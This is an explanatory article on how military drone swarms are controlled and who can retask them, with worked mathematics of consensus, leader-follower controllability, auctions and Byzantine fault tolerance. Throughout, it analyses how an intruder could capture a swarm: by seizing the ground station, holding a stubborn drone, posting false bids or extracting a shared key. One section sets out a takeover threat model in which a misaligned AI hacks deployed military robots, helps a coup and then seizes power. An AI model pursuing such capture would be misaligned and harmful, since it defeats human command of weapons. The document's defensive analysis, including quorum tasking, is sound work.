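# Centralized and distributed control of military drone swarms

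## How a drone swarm is controlled and who can give it a new task

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate on a shared task. Most are small aircraft, but they can also be boats or ground robots. Armed forces want swarms for searching large areas, guarding perimeters, overwhelming air defences and striking a target from several sides. Nobody can fly a hundred aircraft by hand, so software does most of the steering, and there are three main ways to organise it. In ground-station control, one station plans every vehicle's actions and sends the commands. In leader-follower control, most vehicles base their motion on that of one or a few leaders. In consensus control, each vehicle repeatedly adjusts to its neighbours until all of them agree on a value such as a heading or a task.

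Experts disagree about how much coordination a group needs before it counts as a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, require only that the robots coordinate their actions towards a goal. They cite experts who would accept two machines and others who want at least 40. They also doubt that the display of 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics qualifies, because an outside computer commanded each drone. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center, in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, set the minimum at three and require all the vehicles to answer to one command authority. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, exclude leader-follower groups and a hundred drones under a single operator, and conclude that they have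 seen no true swarm anywhere. Bates's company licenses software for swarms in this narrow sense, which is a possible conflict of interest. The broad definition is more useful for asking who can redirect a fleet, because a hundred armed drones controlled from one console are just as dangerous whether or not they count as a swarm.

### From central control to emergent coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli build on an ordering that Paul Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, set out while at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It runs from the most central arrangement to the least:

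1. Centralized control: the drones send what they sense to a central planner, which gives each drone its own task.
2. Hierarchical control: "squad" controllers direct the individual drones, and higher-level controllers direct the squads.
3. Coordination by consensus: the drones exchange messages and settle on a solution by voting or by auction.
4. Emergent coordination: each drone reacts to the others, as birds do in a flock, and order arises without anyone planning it.

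Ground-station control comes first on the list, and leader-follower control is usually a form of hierarchical control. If drones that coordinate by consensus cannot exchange messages, they have to coordinate by watching each other, which is called emergent coordination.

Scharre's reasons for choosing one arrangement over another mostly concern radio links. A central planner finds a good plan quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect data from every drone and send each one instructions. Voting and auctions work with less bandwidth. Drones that coordinate by sight send each other no messages that could be jammed, but their commander is less able to predict what they will do. Scharre expected the best swarm to switch arrangements during a mission as conditions changed. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) simulates this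 idea, with a language model switching the swarm between central, hierarchical and "holonic" control, in which self-contained groups nest inside larger ones. Under central control, the energy each simulated drone uses for communication grows in step with the size of the swarm.

Sources define centralized, decentralized and distributed control differently. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey, classes leader-follower methods as centralized. It uses "decentralized" for drones that act on their own sensors without exchanging messages, and "distributed" for drones that communicate a great deal. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli record another usage, in which "distributed" describes the division of labour, so a system can be both distributed and centralized. They describe the central controller as a robot flying with the swarm, while Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone swarms*, describes it as a station on the ground.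 To seize the central controller, an attacker would need to catch an aircraft in the first case and break into a building or a computer in the second.

### Four questions inside one word

The question of whether a drone swarm's control is centralized or distributed combines at least four separate questions: who sets the mission, who divides it into tasks, who computes each drone's movement, and how messages travel.

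Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make a similar distinction between command (the orders people give), control (how the system divides those orders into tasks for the robots) and coordination (how the robots carry out the tasks together). The radio network should be considered separately. Messages may all pass through an access point, which is a fixed radio hub, or they may hop from vehicle to vehicle over a mesh network, which has no hub. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend a mesh for swarms under a central planner, so a fleet without a radio hub can still have a centralized chain of command.

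Tasking authority is the power to set or change a swarm's mission, regardless of who or what computes its movements. Retasking is the use of that power after launch. Capture means gaining tasking authority without the right to it, and the captor may be an outsider, an insider or an AI system.

A swarm's drones can share task allocation, movement control and communication among themselves while one party keeps the authority to give the swarm new tasks. Vásárhelyi, a physicist whose team flew flocks of 50 to 100 quadcopters outdoors without a central controller, says the operator of a decentralized swarm decides what it should do and sends the drones a few global settings, such as the area of operations. The drones coordinate their flight plans with each other, but anyone who can change the area of operations can move the swarm.

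*Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, for search and rescue. Each group of drones keeps its own copy of a shared task list, and the groups merge their copies when they are in contact. The drones bid for tasks with no central arbiter, and if the radio network splits, each fragment elects a local leader. Even in this highly distributed design, a constant in the allocation formula gives the mission operator's tasks priority over those the drones discover for themselves.

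The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that Ukrainian units already use. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group. Every drone connects to a single control interface.

Scharre claims that a swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although an enemy could still take parts of it. The argument about crippling is sound, because the drones carry on when any one of them is lost. But Scharre's swarm still acts on a commander's intent, and if that intent can change in flight, a channel has to carry the change. An intruder who can use that channel in the commander's name can hijack the whole swarm. Designers could close the channel at launch, but few users would want that. In *Designing for Doctrine*, US Air Force Captain Enloe argues for self-reliant drones that keep working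 in a communications blackout, but still wants it to be possible to re-route any swarm in flight.

### One order, three designs

Suppose a hundred drones are searching a valley and their commander wants them in the next one.

Under ground-station control, the operator marks the new valley and the station computes a hundred routes. It sends each drone its own instructions, and the drones send back their positions so that the station can correct them. The drones do not need to communicate with each other, which keeps them simple and cheap. If the station fails, the drones receive no new instructions and do whatever their makers programmed in advance, such as hover, land or fly home. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich propose adding a spare command node that takes over automatically. This would deal with breakdowns, but it would also add a second machine from which someone could command the whole fleet.

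Under leader-follower control, the hundred drones could fly as ten squads, each with one leader and nine followers, so the station would send ten orders. A leader may fly to the new valley while its followers keep their places around it, or, in a more complex version that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, it may assign each follower its own task. If the station fails, the squads can finish their current job but can't receive a new one. If a leader fails, the followers need a rule for choosing a new one. In two examples that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give for swarms with a controller on board, the robot with the lowest tail number takes over, or the one flying highest does, as long as it has the equipment to lead.

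Such rules protect a swarm that loses its leader, but they do little if the leader is captured, because a captured drone keeps flying and sending orders and so doesn't trigger the handover. The altitude rule might even help an intruder. Someone who controlled a capable follower and could shoot down the leader would only have to fly the follower above the other drones to make it the new leader.

Under consensus control, the station broadcasts one message containing the boundary of the new valley, and the drones relay it over the mesh. They then divide the ground among themselves, perhaps by an auction in which each strip goes to the drone that can reach it most easily. Each drone plots its own path. If the station fails, the search continues, and if a drone drops out, the others can auction its strip again. But the drones will stay in that valley until they receive a new task from someone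 with the authority to give one.

We now consider an intruder in each position, assuming that the drones obey any order carrying the station's credentials and that only the station holds those credentials.

| The intruder holds | Ground-station control | Leader-follower control | Consensus control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The station | All 100 drones | All 100, through the ten leaders | All 100, with one broadcast |
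| A leader | No such drone | That leader and its nine followers | No such drone |
| An ordinary drone | One drone, plus false reports to the planner | One drone, plus false reports to its leader | One drone, or all 100 if the agreement rule has no defence against liars |

Moving computation from the control station to the drones changes what happens when the station fails. It does not limit what an unauthorized person who gains control of the station can do with the swarm, which is the same in every design.

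Consensus can be the most vulnerable of the three designs when an intruder controls an ordinary drone. In its simplest version, each drone keeps shifting its heading towards the average of its neighbours' headings, so one drone that never shifts will eventually turn a connected group to its own heading. Better rules can limit this, but they require extra links and computation. In all three designs, if every drone carries the same secret key for checking orders, an intruder who extracts it from one wreck can give orders as if from the station.

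Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call the broadcast arrangement "ensemble-level" control and rightly credit it with having no single point of failure. But it also makes it very easy for one person to retask a large fleet, and one order can move more drones as the drones work out more for themselves. In an interview with Roght (2017), *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre roughly estimated that a person directing vehicles one at a time can manage fewer than ten, while a person who tasks the swarm as a unit can send 50, 100 or 1,000, because the size of the group makes no difference to the user.

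Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich would dispute that this is "very easy". They rate decentralized swarms low on adaptability because changing what such a swarm does often means changing the local rules in every drone, which is slower than sending out a new central plan. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge instead that a command to the whole group takes effect sooner than one that a controller must translate for each robot. Both judgments are qualitative, and they probably concern different kinds of order. An order to search the next valley uses behaviour the drones already have and needs only a new boundary, while an order to stop searching and start jamming radars may need software that nobody loaded. The drones' existing behaviours may be enough for an intruder's purposes.

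### Why one tasking point matters for AI risk

If a swarm takes its tasks from a single point, whoever controls that point controls every vehicle that obeys it, and the controller could be an AI system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the possibility that AI systems much better at hacking than those of its time could take over robots a military has already deployed. A fraction of a country's forces might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. The paper is mainly about small groups of people using AI to seize power, but it adds that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might help with such a coup and then take power itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about the number of "fingers on the button", fearing that one person or a handful could operate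 a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Forethought suggests two remedies that change who can set the mission but not how the drones fly. The first is to have different groups of weapons report to different officers. In the valley, ten officers would each command ten drones, so anyone who took over one console could redirect only ten. The second keeps all hundred drones together but uses quorum tasking, in which an order takes effect only when a set number of separate parties approve it. Each drone might check for three approvals out of five before turning towards the new valley. An AI that had taken over one officer's console would then need two more approvals, which is a real obstacle only if the other consoles do not share the flaw that let it into the first.

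## The mathematics of central, leader-follower and consensus control

### What a central planner computes and sends

Under ground-station control, the station's computing load and its radio load both grow with the fleet.

Under central control, the radio load grows in proportion to the number of drones. Suppose the station corrects each drone's course ten times a second and each drone reports its position just as often. A hundred drones then need 2,000 messages a second, and a thousand need 20,000. Drones that share a channel have to take turns, so once the channel is full, messages arrive late or not at all. In a mesh, individual orders take more transmissions because distant drones need relays. If a hundred drones fly in a line with the station at one end, and each order passes from drone to drone, an order to the nearest takes one transmission and an order to the farthest takes 100. Sending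 each drone its own order takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 transmissions.

A broadcast order avoids most of this. Every drone in range hears the same transmission, so the station sends one message whether it has ten drones or a thousand. In the line of a hundred, each drone except the last repeats the message once, which makes 100 transmissions instead of 5,050, and only one of them comes from the station. But giving each drone its own destination would require broadcasting the whole list, which grows with the fleet. To keep the message short, each drone has to work out for itself what to do.

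That takes onboard computing power, which small drones lack. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reviews drones that weigh less than 50 grams and can spare only 5 to 15 percent of their power for electronics, which often leaves the processor less than a tenth of a watt. Such drones rely on simple local rules. One 27-gram drone flies towards its goal until it meets an obstacle, then follows the obstacle's edge until the way is clear. Its program uses less than 200 kilobytes of memory.

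The station's own computing load depends on what it has to plan. There are 120 ways to assign five drones to five destinations, and about 9 × 10^157 ways to assign a hundred to a hundred, but the station doesn't have to try them all. If the aim is just to minimise total distance, the Hungarian method, dating from 1955, finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the fleet size. For a hundred drones, that is about a million steps, which a laptop can easily handle. Planning gets much harder when each drone must visit several places in a good order, or when the planner has to keep all the flight paths apart. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs that might collide, and a thousand form 499,500.

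Designers can reduce the station's workload by having it choose only the destinations while the drones control their own flight. Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, simulate a swarm that works this way, using a simple test with five drones on a flat map. A larger aircraft, the mothership, assigns the destinations, and each drone picks its own movements with a small neural network. To improve an assignment, the mothership considers two drones at a time and swaps their destinations if that shortens their combined distance by more than a small margin. With five drones, there are only ten pairs to check. In a test, one swap reduced the total distance by 0.78 percent. The simulated drones finished their task in 84 time steps with the mothership's guidance, compared with 100 for a learned controller without it.

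The mothership in this design can assign tasks to every drone but does not fly them directly. It also sends each drone a speed limit, a safety margin and a setting for how strongly to avoid collisions. Drones that lose contact keep following the last valid guidance they received. Someone who controlled the mothership for a minute could therefore redirect the whole swarm and then cut the link, and the drones would continue to the new destination.

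### Agreement by averaging

In the simplest form of consensus control, each drone repeatedly replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours', where a neighbour is any drone it can hear. If $x_i(t)$ is the heading of drone $i$ at round $t$, and $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, the rule is

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{x_i(t)+\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j(t)}{1+|N_i|}$$

The idea of consensus is older than drone swarms. *On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* (2008) cites a 1984 thesis by John Tsitsiklis at MIT and later work in which Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse applied nearest-neighbour rules to groups of moving vehicles.

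For example, four drones, A, B, C and D, are linked in a ring, so each receives the headings of its two neighbors. Their initial headings are 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees. In each round, every drone averages its own heading with those of its neighbors and turns to the result. In the first round, A turns to (0 + 40 + 120) / 3, or about 53 degrees, and D turns to about 67. B and C stay at 40 and 80 because their neighbors' headings average to their own.

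Each heading enters three averages and counts for a third in each, so the four headings still add up to 240 after the round. Because the total never changes, the drones can only agree on 240 / 4 = 60 degrees. The largest distance from 60 falls to a third of its previous value in every round, from 60 degrees to 20, 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7, so every drone is within a degree of 60 after four rounds.

Now D ignores its neighbours' headings. It keeps flying at 120 degrees and sending them that heading, while the other three follow the rule as before.

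| Round | All four average (A, B, C, D) | D stays at 120 (A, B, C, D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 40, 80, 120 | 0, 40, 80, 120 |
| 1 | 53, 40, 80, 67 | 53, 40, 80, 120 |
| 2 | 53, 58, 62, 67 | 71, 58, 80, 120 |
| 4 | 59, 60, 60, 61 | 91, 80, 92, 120 |
| 10 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 112, 109, 112, 120 |
| 22 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 119, 119, 119, 120 |

All four end at 120. D needs no special rank, password or majority for this. It only has to keep its own value fixed while the others keep adjusting theirs. Nothing in the rule prevents this takeover, though it is slower than honest agreement because the gap to 120 eventually shrinks by only about a fifth per round.

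A second stubborn drone with a different value can block a takeover, but the swarm then never agrees. If A stays at 0 and D stays at 120, then B averages 0, 40 and 80 and stays at 40, while C averages 40, 80 and 120 and stays at 80.

### When averaging works

The drones agree if information from at least one of them can reach all the others, directly or through relays. Such a network contains what graph theorists call a directed spanning tree. *Consensus in continuous-time multi-agent systems under discontinuous nonlinear protocols* (2013) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a broad family of averaging rules on a fixed network. If the ring breaks into two pairs, A with B and C with D, the first pair settles at 20 degrees and the second at 100.

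The condition can hold even if D is stubborn and ignores every other drone, as long as D's heading reaches all of them. When links run one way, the agreed value is a weighted average of the starting headings, and a drone that influences all the others without being influenced by any of them has all the weight. The theorem still guarantees agreement in this case, but the honest drones converge to D's starting heading, whatever their own headings were.

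Links come and go in flight, but a swarm can agree even if its network is never connected at any one moment. For simple averaging systems with changing links, *Distributed Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems with Switching Directed Topologies* (2014) reports that agreement requires only that the links present over time jointly contain a spanning tree. Suppose four drones average their values in pairs, A with B and C with D in the first round, then B with C and D with A in the second. If the first round brings A and B to 20 and C and D to 100, the second brings all four to 60, even though the network is in two separate pieces in each round.

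*Consensus of Multiagent Systems under Communication Failure* (Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues, 2024) widens the range of connection failures under which agents are certain to agree, but *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (2025) finds that failures slow agreement.

Consensus also slows as the swarm grows. In a ring of a hundred drones, each one still hears only two neighbours, so its radio load is the same as in the ring of four. But information has to travel around the ring, and a broad disagreement between one side and the other takes about 3,500 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its size. At ten rounds a second, that is nearly six minutes. If all hundred drones could hear each other, they would agree in a single round, but each would have to take in 99 messages. Real mesh networks fall between these two cases.

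A station can broadcast "turn to 60 degrees" with far less communication than a large ring of drones needs to agree on that heading by averaging. Averaging is useful when no central party knows the answer or the drones can't reach the one that does, but it is a poor way to pass on a decision a commander has already made. This is probably a large part of why swarms that coordinate their own flying still receive their missions from one place.

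### Leaders on purpose

Leader-follower control deliberately makes one drone, D, ignore the others. The designer gives D the route and lets the others average. *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) defines leaders as members that do not follow the agreement rule. It proves that in a connected network, leaders that all hold the same constant value draw every follower to that value.

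So a compromised drone and an appointed leader can do exactly the same arithmetic, and the difference is whether anyone authorised it. If each follower takes its heading only from the leader, a follower that goes off course affects no other drone. But if the followers also average among themselves, perhaps to keep the formation tidy, any of them can become a second leader by keeping its heading fixed. The group then ends up somewhere between the two leaders' headings, as the ring did when A and D both stayed fixed.

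A commander might want to bring each drone to a different value while instructing only the leaders, which is harder than bringing them all to one heading. Control theorists call a system controllable if a suitable input can drive it from any starting state to any final state in finite time, as the review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains. In 2004, Herbert Tanner asked when a group of averaging followers is controllable in this sense. *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Networks* (2016) credits Tanner with first formulating the problem and with giving an exact answer in terms of the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the followers' links.

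The ring shows what can go wrong. D leads, and A and C both listen to D and B. After each round, the difference between A's heading and C's is

(A + B + D) / 3 − (B + C + D) / 3 = (A − C) / 3

The equation no longer contains D, so the gap between A and C shrinks to a third of its size whatever D does, and D can never send A and C in opposite directions.

The general test, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced in the 1960s, gives the same result. We list how the leader's signal affects the followers directly, after one more round and after two, then check whether these effects point in as many independent directions as there are followers. For A, B and C the directions are (1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 3), ignoring their overall size. The first and third numbers always match, so the leader can steer the three followers in only two independent ways.

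Rahmani and colleagues trace the failure to symmetry. If two followers could swap places without changing the network's links or the leader's position in it, the leader can't steer them independently. A ring with one leader always has this problem, but a line with the leader at one end never does, because each round of averaging carries the leader's signal to one more drone. The worst case is a network in which every drone hears every other. All the followers are then interchangeable, and a commander would have to make 99 out of a hundred drones leaders. The paper also constructs an asymmetric network that one leader can't fully control, so symmetry isn't the only obstacle.

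Extra links therefore help the drones reach a common heading quickly, but they can make it harder for a leader to send the group's members to different places.

### How many leaders are enough?

Liu, Slotine and Barabási generalized the question in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They looked for the smallest number of separate input signals that would control a whole network, and called the nodes that receive those signals "driver nodes". Their method selects as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no selected link points to needs its own signal.

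"Controllability of complex networks" found that sparse networks with uneven connections need the most driver nodes, and that drivers tend not to be the best-connected nodes. MIT News put the share of drivers at around 80 percent of nodes in sparse networks, such as those that regulate genes, and about 10 percent in dense ones, such as networks of neurons.

A swarm that needs many drivers can still be easy to capture. Take one of the valley squads, with a leader and nine followers that listen only to it. At most one link out of the leader can be selected, which covers one follower. The other eight and the leader need their own signals, so the squad needs nine drivers. It needs that many only to send each drone to an independently chosen place. An intruder who seizes the leader can take all ten drones to the next valley, which may be all the intruder wants.

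*Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) presents a related measure of how much of a network a single node can control, which has the same limitation. In a hierarchy without loops, a node's score depends only on its layer. A leader with ninety direct followers therefore scores the same as one with nine in the same layer, although its capture would be worse.

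Liu and colleagues find that dense networks are easy to control, while Rahmani and colleagues find that a fully connected network is the hardest of all. The results differ mostly because of their assumptions about link strengths. Rahmani and colleagues have every drone give every neighbour equal weight, which creates the symmetry. Liu and colleagues let the strengths take almost any values, and small differences between them are enough to break it. *Graph-Theoretic Characterizations of Structural Controllability for Multi-Agent System with Switching Topology* (2012) takes the second approach for leaders and followers, and proves that a fixed network is controllable for suitable strengths exactly when every connected cluster of followers has a link to a leader. Under this approach, a hundred drones that all hear each other need only one leader instead of 99.

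Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raise another objection to the driver counts in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Liu and colleagues assumed by default that a node left alone never changes. Most real components drift back towards a resting state, and once the model includes this, one signal is enough to control essentially any network. In the simplest proof, that signal goes to every node. If all the nodes respond at different speeds, a carefully timed signal can in principle push each one to a different state.

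Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion neither reasonable nor practical for real networks. They think it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that control is possible in theory but takes an impractical amount of effort. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) find that the energy needed to move a network's state in different directions depends strongly on the number of driver nodes. A hundred drones with one leader and almost identical link strengths might pass the mathematical test for controllability and still be impossible to steer independently in practice.

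The proof distinguishes drivers from "driven" nodes, and *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) makes this distinction explicit. One driver can be connected to any number of driven nodes. A broadcast to a hundred drones that plot their own routes has one driver and a hundred driven nodes. The relevant number for anyone worried about capture is how many independent parties must supply the signal, which is one in this case.

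### Steering a group that has no leader

The stubborn drone in the ring sent its heading to its neighbours. Animals in a herd or a school often can't communicate their heading, yet a few that know the way can guide the rest. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, built a simulation to find out how.

Each simulated animal first turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If none is, it moves towards the neighbours within its range and lines up with them. A few informed members also have a preferred direction, which they multiply by a weight ω and add to the direction they would otherwise have taken. They then move in the resulting direction. At ω = 0 they ignore their own information, near 1 they balance it against staying with the group, and above 1 they mostly follow it. The others don't know who is informed,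 or whether anyone is.

Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with a given accuracy. The paper compares this with honeybee swarms, in which about 5 percent of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. In simulated groups of 50 with five informed members, a heavier weight on the preferred direction made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up. In the ring, D could hold out forever without losing anyone, but a member of a moving group that gives its own direction too much weight may become separated from the others.

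Couzin and colleagues then gave two factions different preferred directions. When the directions were close together, the group took a course between them. When they were far apart and the factions were equal in size, the group chose one of the two directions at random. When six members of a group of 100 preferred one direction and five preferred the other, the larger faction generally prevailed if the directions differed enough, even though the other 89 members had no preference.

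If a commander retasks a leaderless swarm of a hundred drones by telling only five of them, an intruder with six might win. An uninformed drone that coordinates by sight has no order to check, since it sees only that its neighbours are turning. A sensible defence would be to give the commander's direction to every drone, so that the intruder's six are up against 94 informed members. Both the threat and the defence are inferred from a model of animals, which the researchers suggested might also help in designing groups of robots.

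### Dividing tasks by auction

Agreeing on a heading doesn't settle which drone searches which part of the valley. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, had the drones bid for tasks and use a form of consensus to agree on the winners. In the simpler of their two methods each drone takes one task. It works as follows:

1. Every drone scores the tasks for itself, for example by how quickly it could reach them.
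2. A drone without a task bids its score on the best one for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of.
3. Each drone sends its neighbours its list of the highest bids and who made them, and keeps the higher bid wherever two lists differ.
4. A drone that discovers a higher bid on its task gives the task up and bids again.

Suppose drones A, B and C must divide three strips of ground among themselves. A and C are out of range of each other, so B relays messages between them.

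| Drone | Score for strip 1 | Score for strip 2 | Score for strip 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 4 |

In round one, A and C both bid on strip 1, and B bids on strip 2. B receives both bids for strip 1, and C's 10 beats A's 9, but A doesn't receive this result until B relays it in round two. A then gives up strip 1 and, in round three, bids 8 for strip 2, which beats B's 6. B moves to strip 3 in round four. The three drones now hold the same list, with C on strip 1, A on strip 2 and B on strip 3. The total score is 23, which happens to be the best possible.

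The drones agree on the highest bid without an auctioneer, and no drone has the full table of scores. Averaging wouldn't work here because "A should do it" and "C should do it" have no meaningful average.

In the second method, each drone builds a bundle of tasks one at a time, always adding the task that raises its total score the most. If another drone outbids it on one of them, it drops that task and everything it added afterwards, because it scored the later tasks assuming it would do the earlier one. If the scores meet certain conditions, mainly that taking on one task never makes another more valuable, both methods end with no two drones on the same task and achieve at least half the best possible total score.

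Military tasks often violate that condition. A strike may be worthless unless a second drone marks the target, or unless a third has already jammed a radar. Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend the auction to such cases in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*. A drone can bid optimistically, hoping another will take the matching task, or pessimistically, only once another has done so.

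Someone has to list the three strips as tasks before the drones can bid for them, and someone has to write the formula that scores them. An intruder who can post a task with a high enough value doesn't need to control any of the drones, because their bidding will efficiently assign the task to one of them.

### What the models leave out

The averaging rule treats headings as ordinary numbers, but headings wrap around at 360 degrees. The average of 350 and 10 is 180, so two drones flying almost due north would both turn south. Engineers can average direction vectors instead, as Couzin and colleagues do, but the proofs for ordinary numbers don't automatically carry over. The averaging rule works in the example ring because the headings all lie within 120 degrees of each other.

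The basic rule also assumes that a drone can change its heading at will, but real aircraft have momentum and react late. More elaborate models give each vehicle both a position and a speed, and researchers have proved that such groups can flock even when some messages fail. Simple averaging also can't reproduce a problem in long lines of followers, where a small jolt to the leader can grow as it passes down the line, so that the last vehicle swings far more than the first.

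Rahmani and colleagues assume that the network stays the same while the drones move, but in a real swarm movement changes the network. A drone that turns towards the next valley may lose one neighbour and gain two others, and a group that one leader could fully control a minute ago may no longer be controllable. *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Networks* (2016) noted that earlier results could not handle the simultaneous loss of links and vehicles, which is likely when a swarm is under fire. Even for a fixed network, *Controllability of networked multiagent systems based on linearized Turing's model* (2023) describes the general conditions for control as difficult to verify. The counts of messages and rounds above are also idealised, because they ignore interference and retransmission, and only field trials can show at what point a particular radio network fails.

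The most important assumption for capture is that every drone sends true information. A drone that averages uses every heading it receives without checking it, and a drone in an auction accepts every bid. A drone sending false bids could claim the highest bid on all three strips and search none of them, and the other two drones would leave the strips to it. The equations also don't represent who has the right to give an order. If D transmits "120", its neighbours respond in the same way whether D is following the commander's route or an intruder's. To guard against an intruder, they need an added safeguard, such as a signature on the order or a limit on how far any one neighbour can change their heading.

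## The mathematics of resisting compromised drones and false orders

A signature on a message lets a drone check who sent it, but a compromised drone can validly sign a false report. A swarm therefore has to limit the harm from false reports as well as reject unauthorized orders. The mathematics of false reports is more than forty years old and gives exact limits. Protection against false orders depends mostly on who holds the signing keys.

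### How many traitors a swarm can outvote

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how an army's generals can agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. The paper proved that without signed messages this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members. Without signed messages, a swarm of 100 drones can therefore guarantee agreement when up to 33 are compromised, but no more.

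Three drones are enough to show why. Suppose drone A passes an order to B and C. B receives "north" from A, but C reports that A said "south". B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent two different orders. B has to fly north if C is lying, so it must fly north in both cases. By the same reasoning, C must fly south if A tells it "south" and B reports "north". A compromised A can therefore send B north and C south. Larger groups have the same problem when a third of their drones are compromised. If a method let 99 drones cope with 33 traitors, three drones could use it to cope with one traitor by each simulating 33 of the 99.

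A fourth drone solves the problem for one traitor. A sends the order to B, C and D, who each tell the other two what they received and then follow the majority. If D lies, B still has two reports of "north" against one of "south". But the number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors. A hundred drones need up to 9,702 messages to handle one traitor, 941,094 for two and about 90 million for three. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but they can't raise the limit of 33 traitors among a hundred drones.

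Lamport and colleagues show that rough agreement, such as the generals attacking within ten minutes of each other, requires just as large a loyal majority as exact agreement.

Signing orders helps, because C then can't claim that A said "south" without producing A's signature on that order. If A has signed conflicting orders, B and C can compare them, see that A is at fault and use the same default. With signatures, the honest drones can agree despite any number of traitors, as long as they can reach each other through honest relays.

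But this only works for messages that honest drones can compare with each other. If a stubborn drone signs "my heading is 120" and sends it to everyone, the copies all match, and plain averaging will still turn the swarm to 120.

### Discarding extreme headings

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, add a filter to the averaging rule. The designer chooses F, the number of false neighbours each drone should be able to tolerate. In every round, each honest drone does the following:

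1. It collects its neighbours' headings and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest of those above its own heading, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest of those below its own heading, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining headings with its own and turns to the result.

Suppose five drones can all hear each other. Four are honest, with headings of 50, 60, 60 and 70 degrees, and the fifth falsely reports 120. With F = 1, the first round goes like this:

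| Honest drone's heading | Headings it receives | Headings it discards | New heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 60, 60, 70, 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 60 | 50, 60, 70, 120 | 50 and 120 | 63.3 |
| 60 | 50, 60, 70, 120 | 50 and 120 | 63.3 |
| 70 | 50, 60, 60, 120 | 50 and 120 | 63.3 |

Plain averaging would have turned all four honest drones to 72 degrees in the first round, already outside the range of their original headings, and eventually to 120. With the filter, they settle at 63.3 degrees, so the false drone has moved them about three degrees from their own average of 60.

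The honest drones' headings always stay between the lowest and highest honest headings, here 50 and 70, whatever the network looks like. If a false heading above a drone's own passes the filter, the drone has discarded F headings at least as high. At most F − 1 of those can be false, so at least one came from an honest neighbour, and the false heading is no higher than that one. The same argument works for headings below the drone's own, so every heading in the average lies within the honest range.

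The wider the range of the honest drones' starting values, the less this guarantee protects the swarm. If their headings start within 20 degrees of each other, a false drone can do little, but if they start out pointing in all directions, the guarantee offers almost no protection. In a 14-member network that LeBlanc and colleagues simulated, a single well-connected false member could still bring the group to any value within the honest members' starting range by starting at that value and never changing it.

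The protection also ends abruptly once an intruder controls F + 1 drones, though without it one drone is enough. With F = 1 and two false drones holding a heading of 120, each honest drone discards one of the false headings and averages in the other, so the group drifts to 120 as before.

The filter also works against a legitimate commander who steers the swarm through one drone, because the other drones discard that drone's heading as extreme. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a filtering network can still follow its leaders to a value they choose. Simple counting shows that at least F + 1 leaders must send the same heading, so the swarm needs at least 2F + 1 leaders if F of them might be compromised.

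### The price in radio links

In the previous section's ring of four drones, the filter would stop D from taking over the swarm, but the honest drones would never agree on a heading. With F = 1 and D fixed at 120, A moves towards B's heading of 40, while B and C each discard both of their neighbours' headings and stay at 40 and 80.

Adding links doesn't necessarily fix this. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four. Each member hears the other three in its group and two in the other group. By the usual measure this network is strong, since five members would have to fail to split it. But suppose one group starts at 20 degrees and the other at 100, with F = 2. Every drone discards both headings it hears from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though no drone is compromised.

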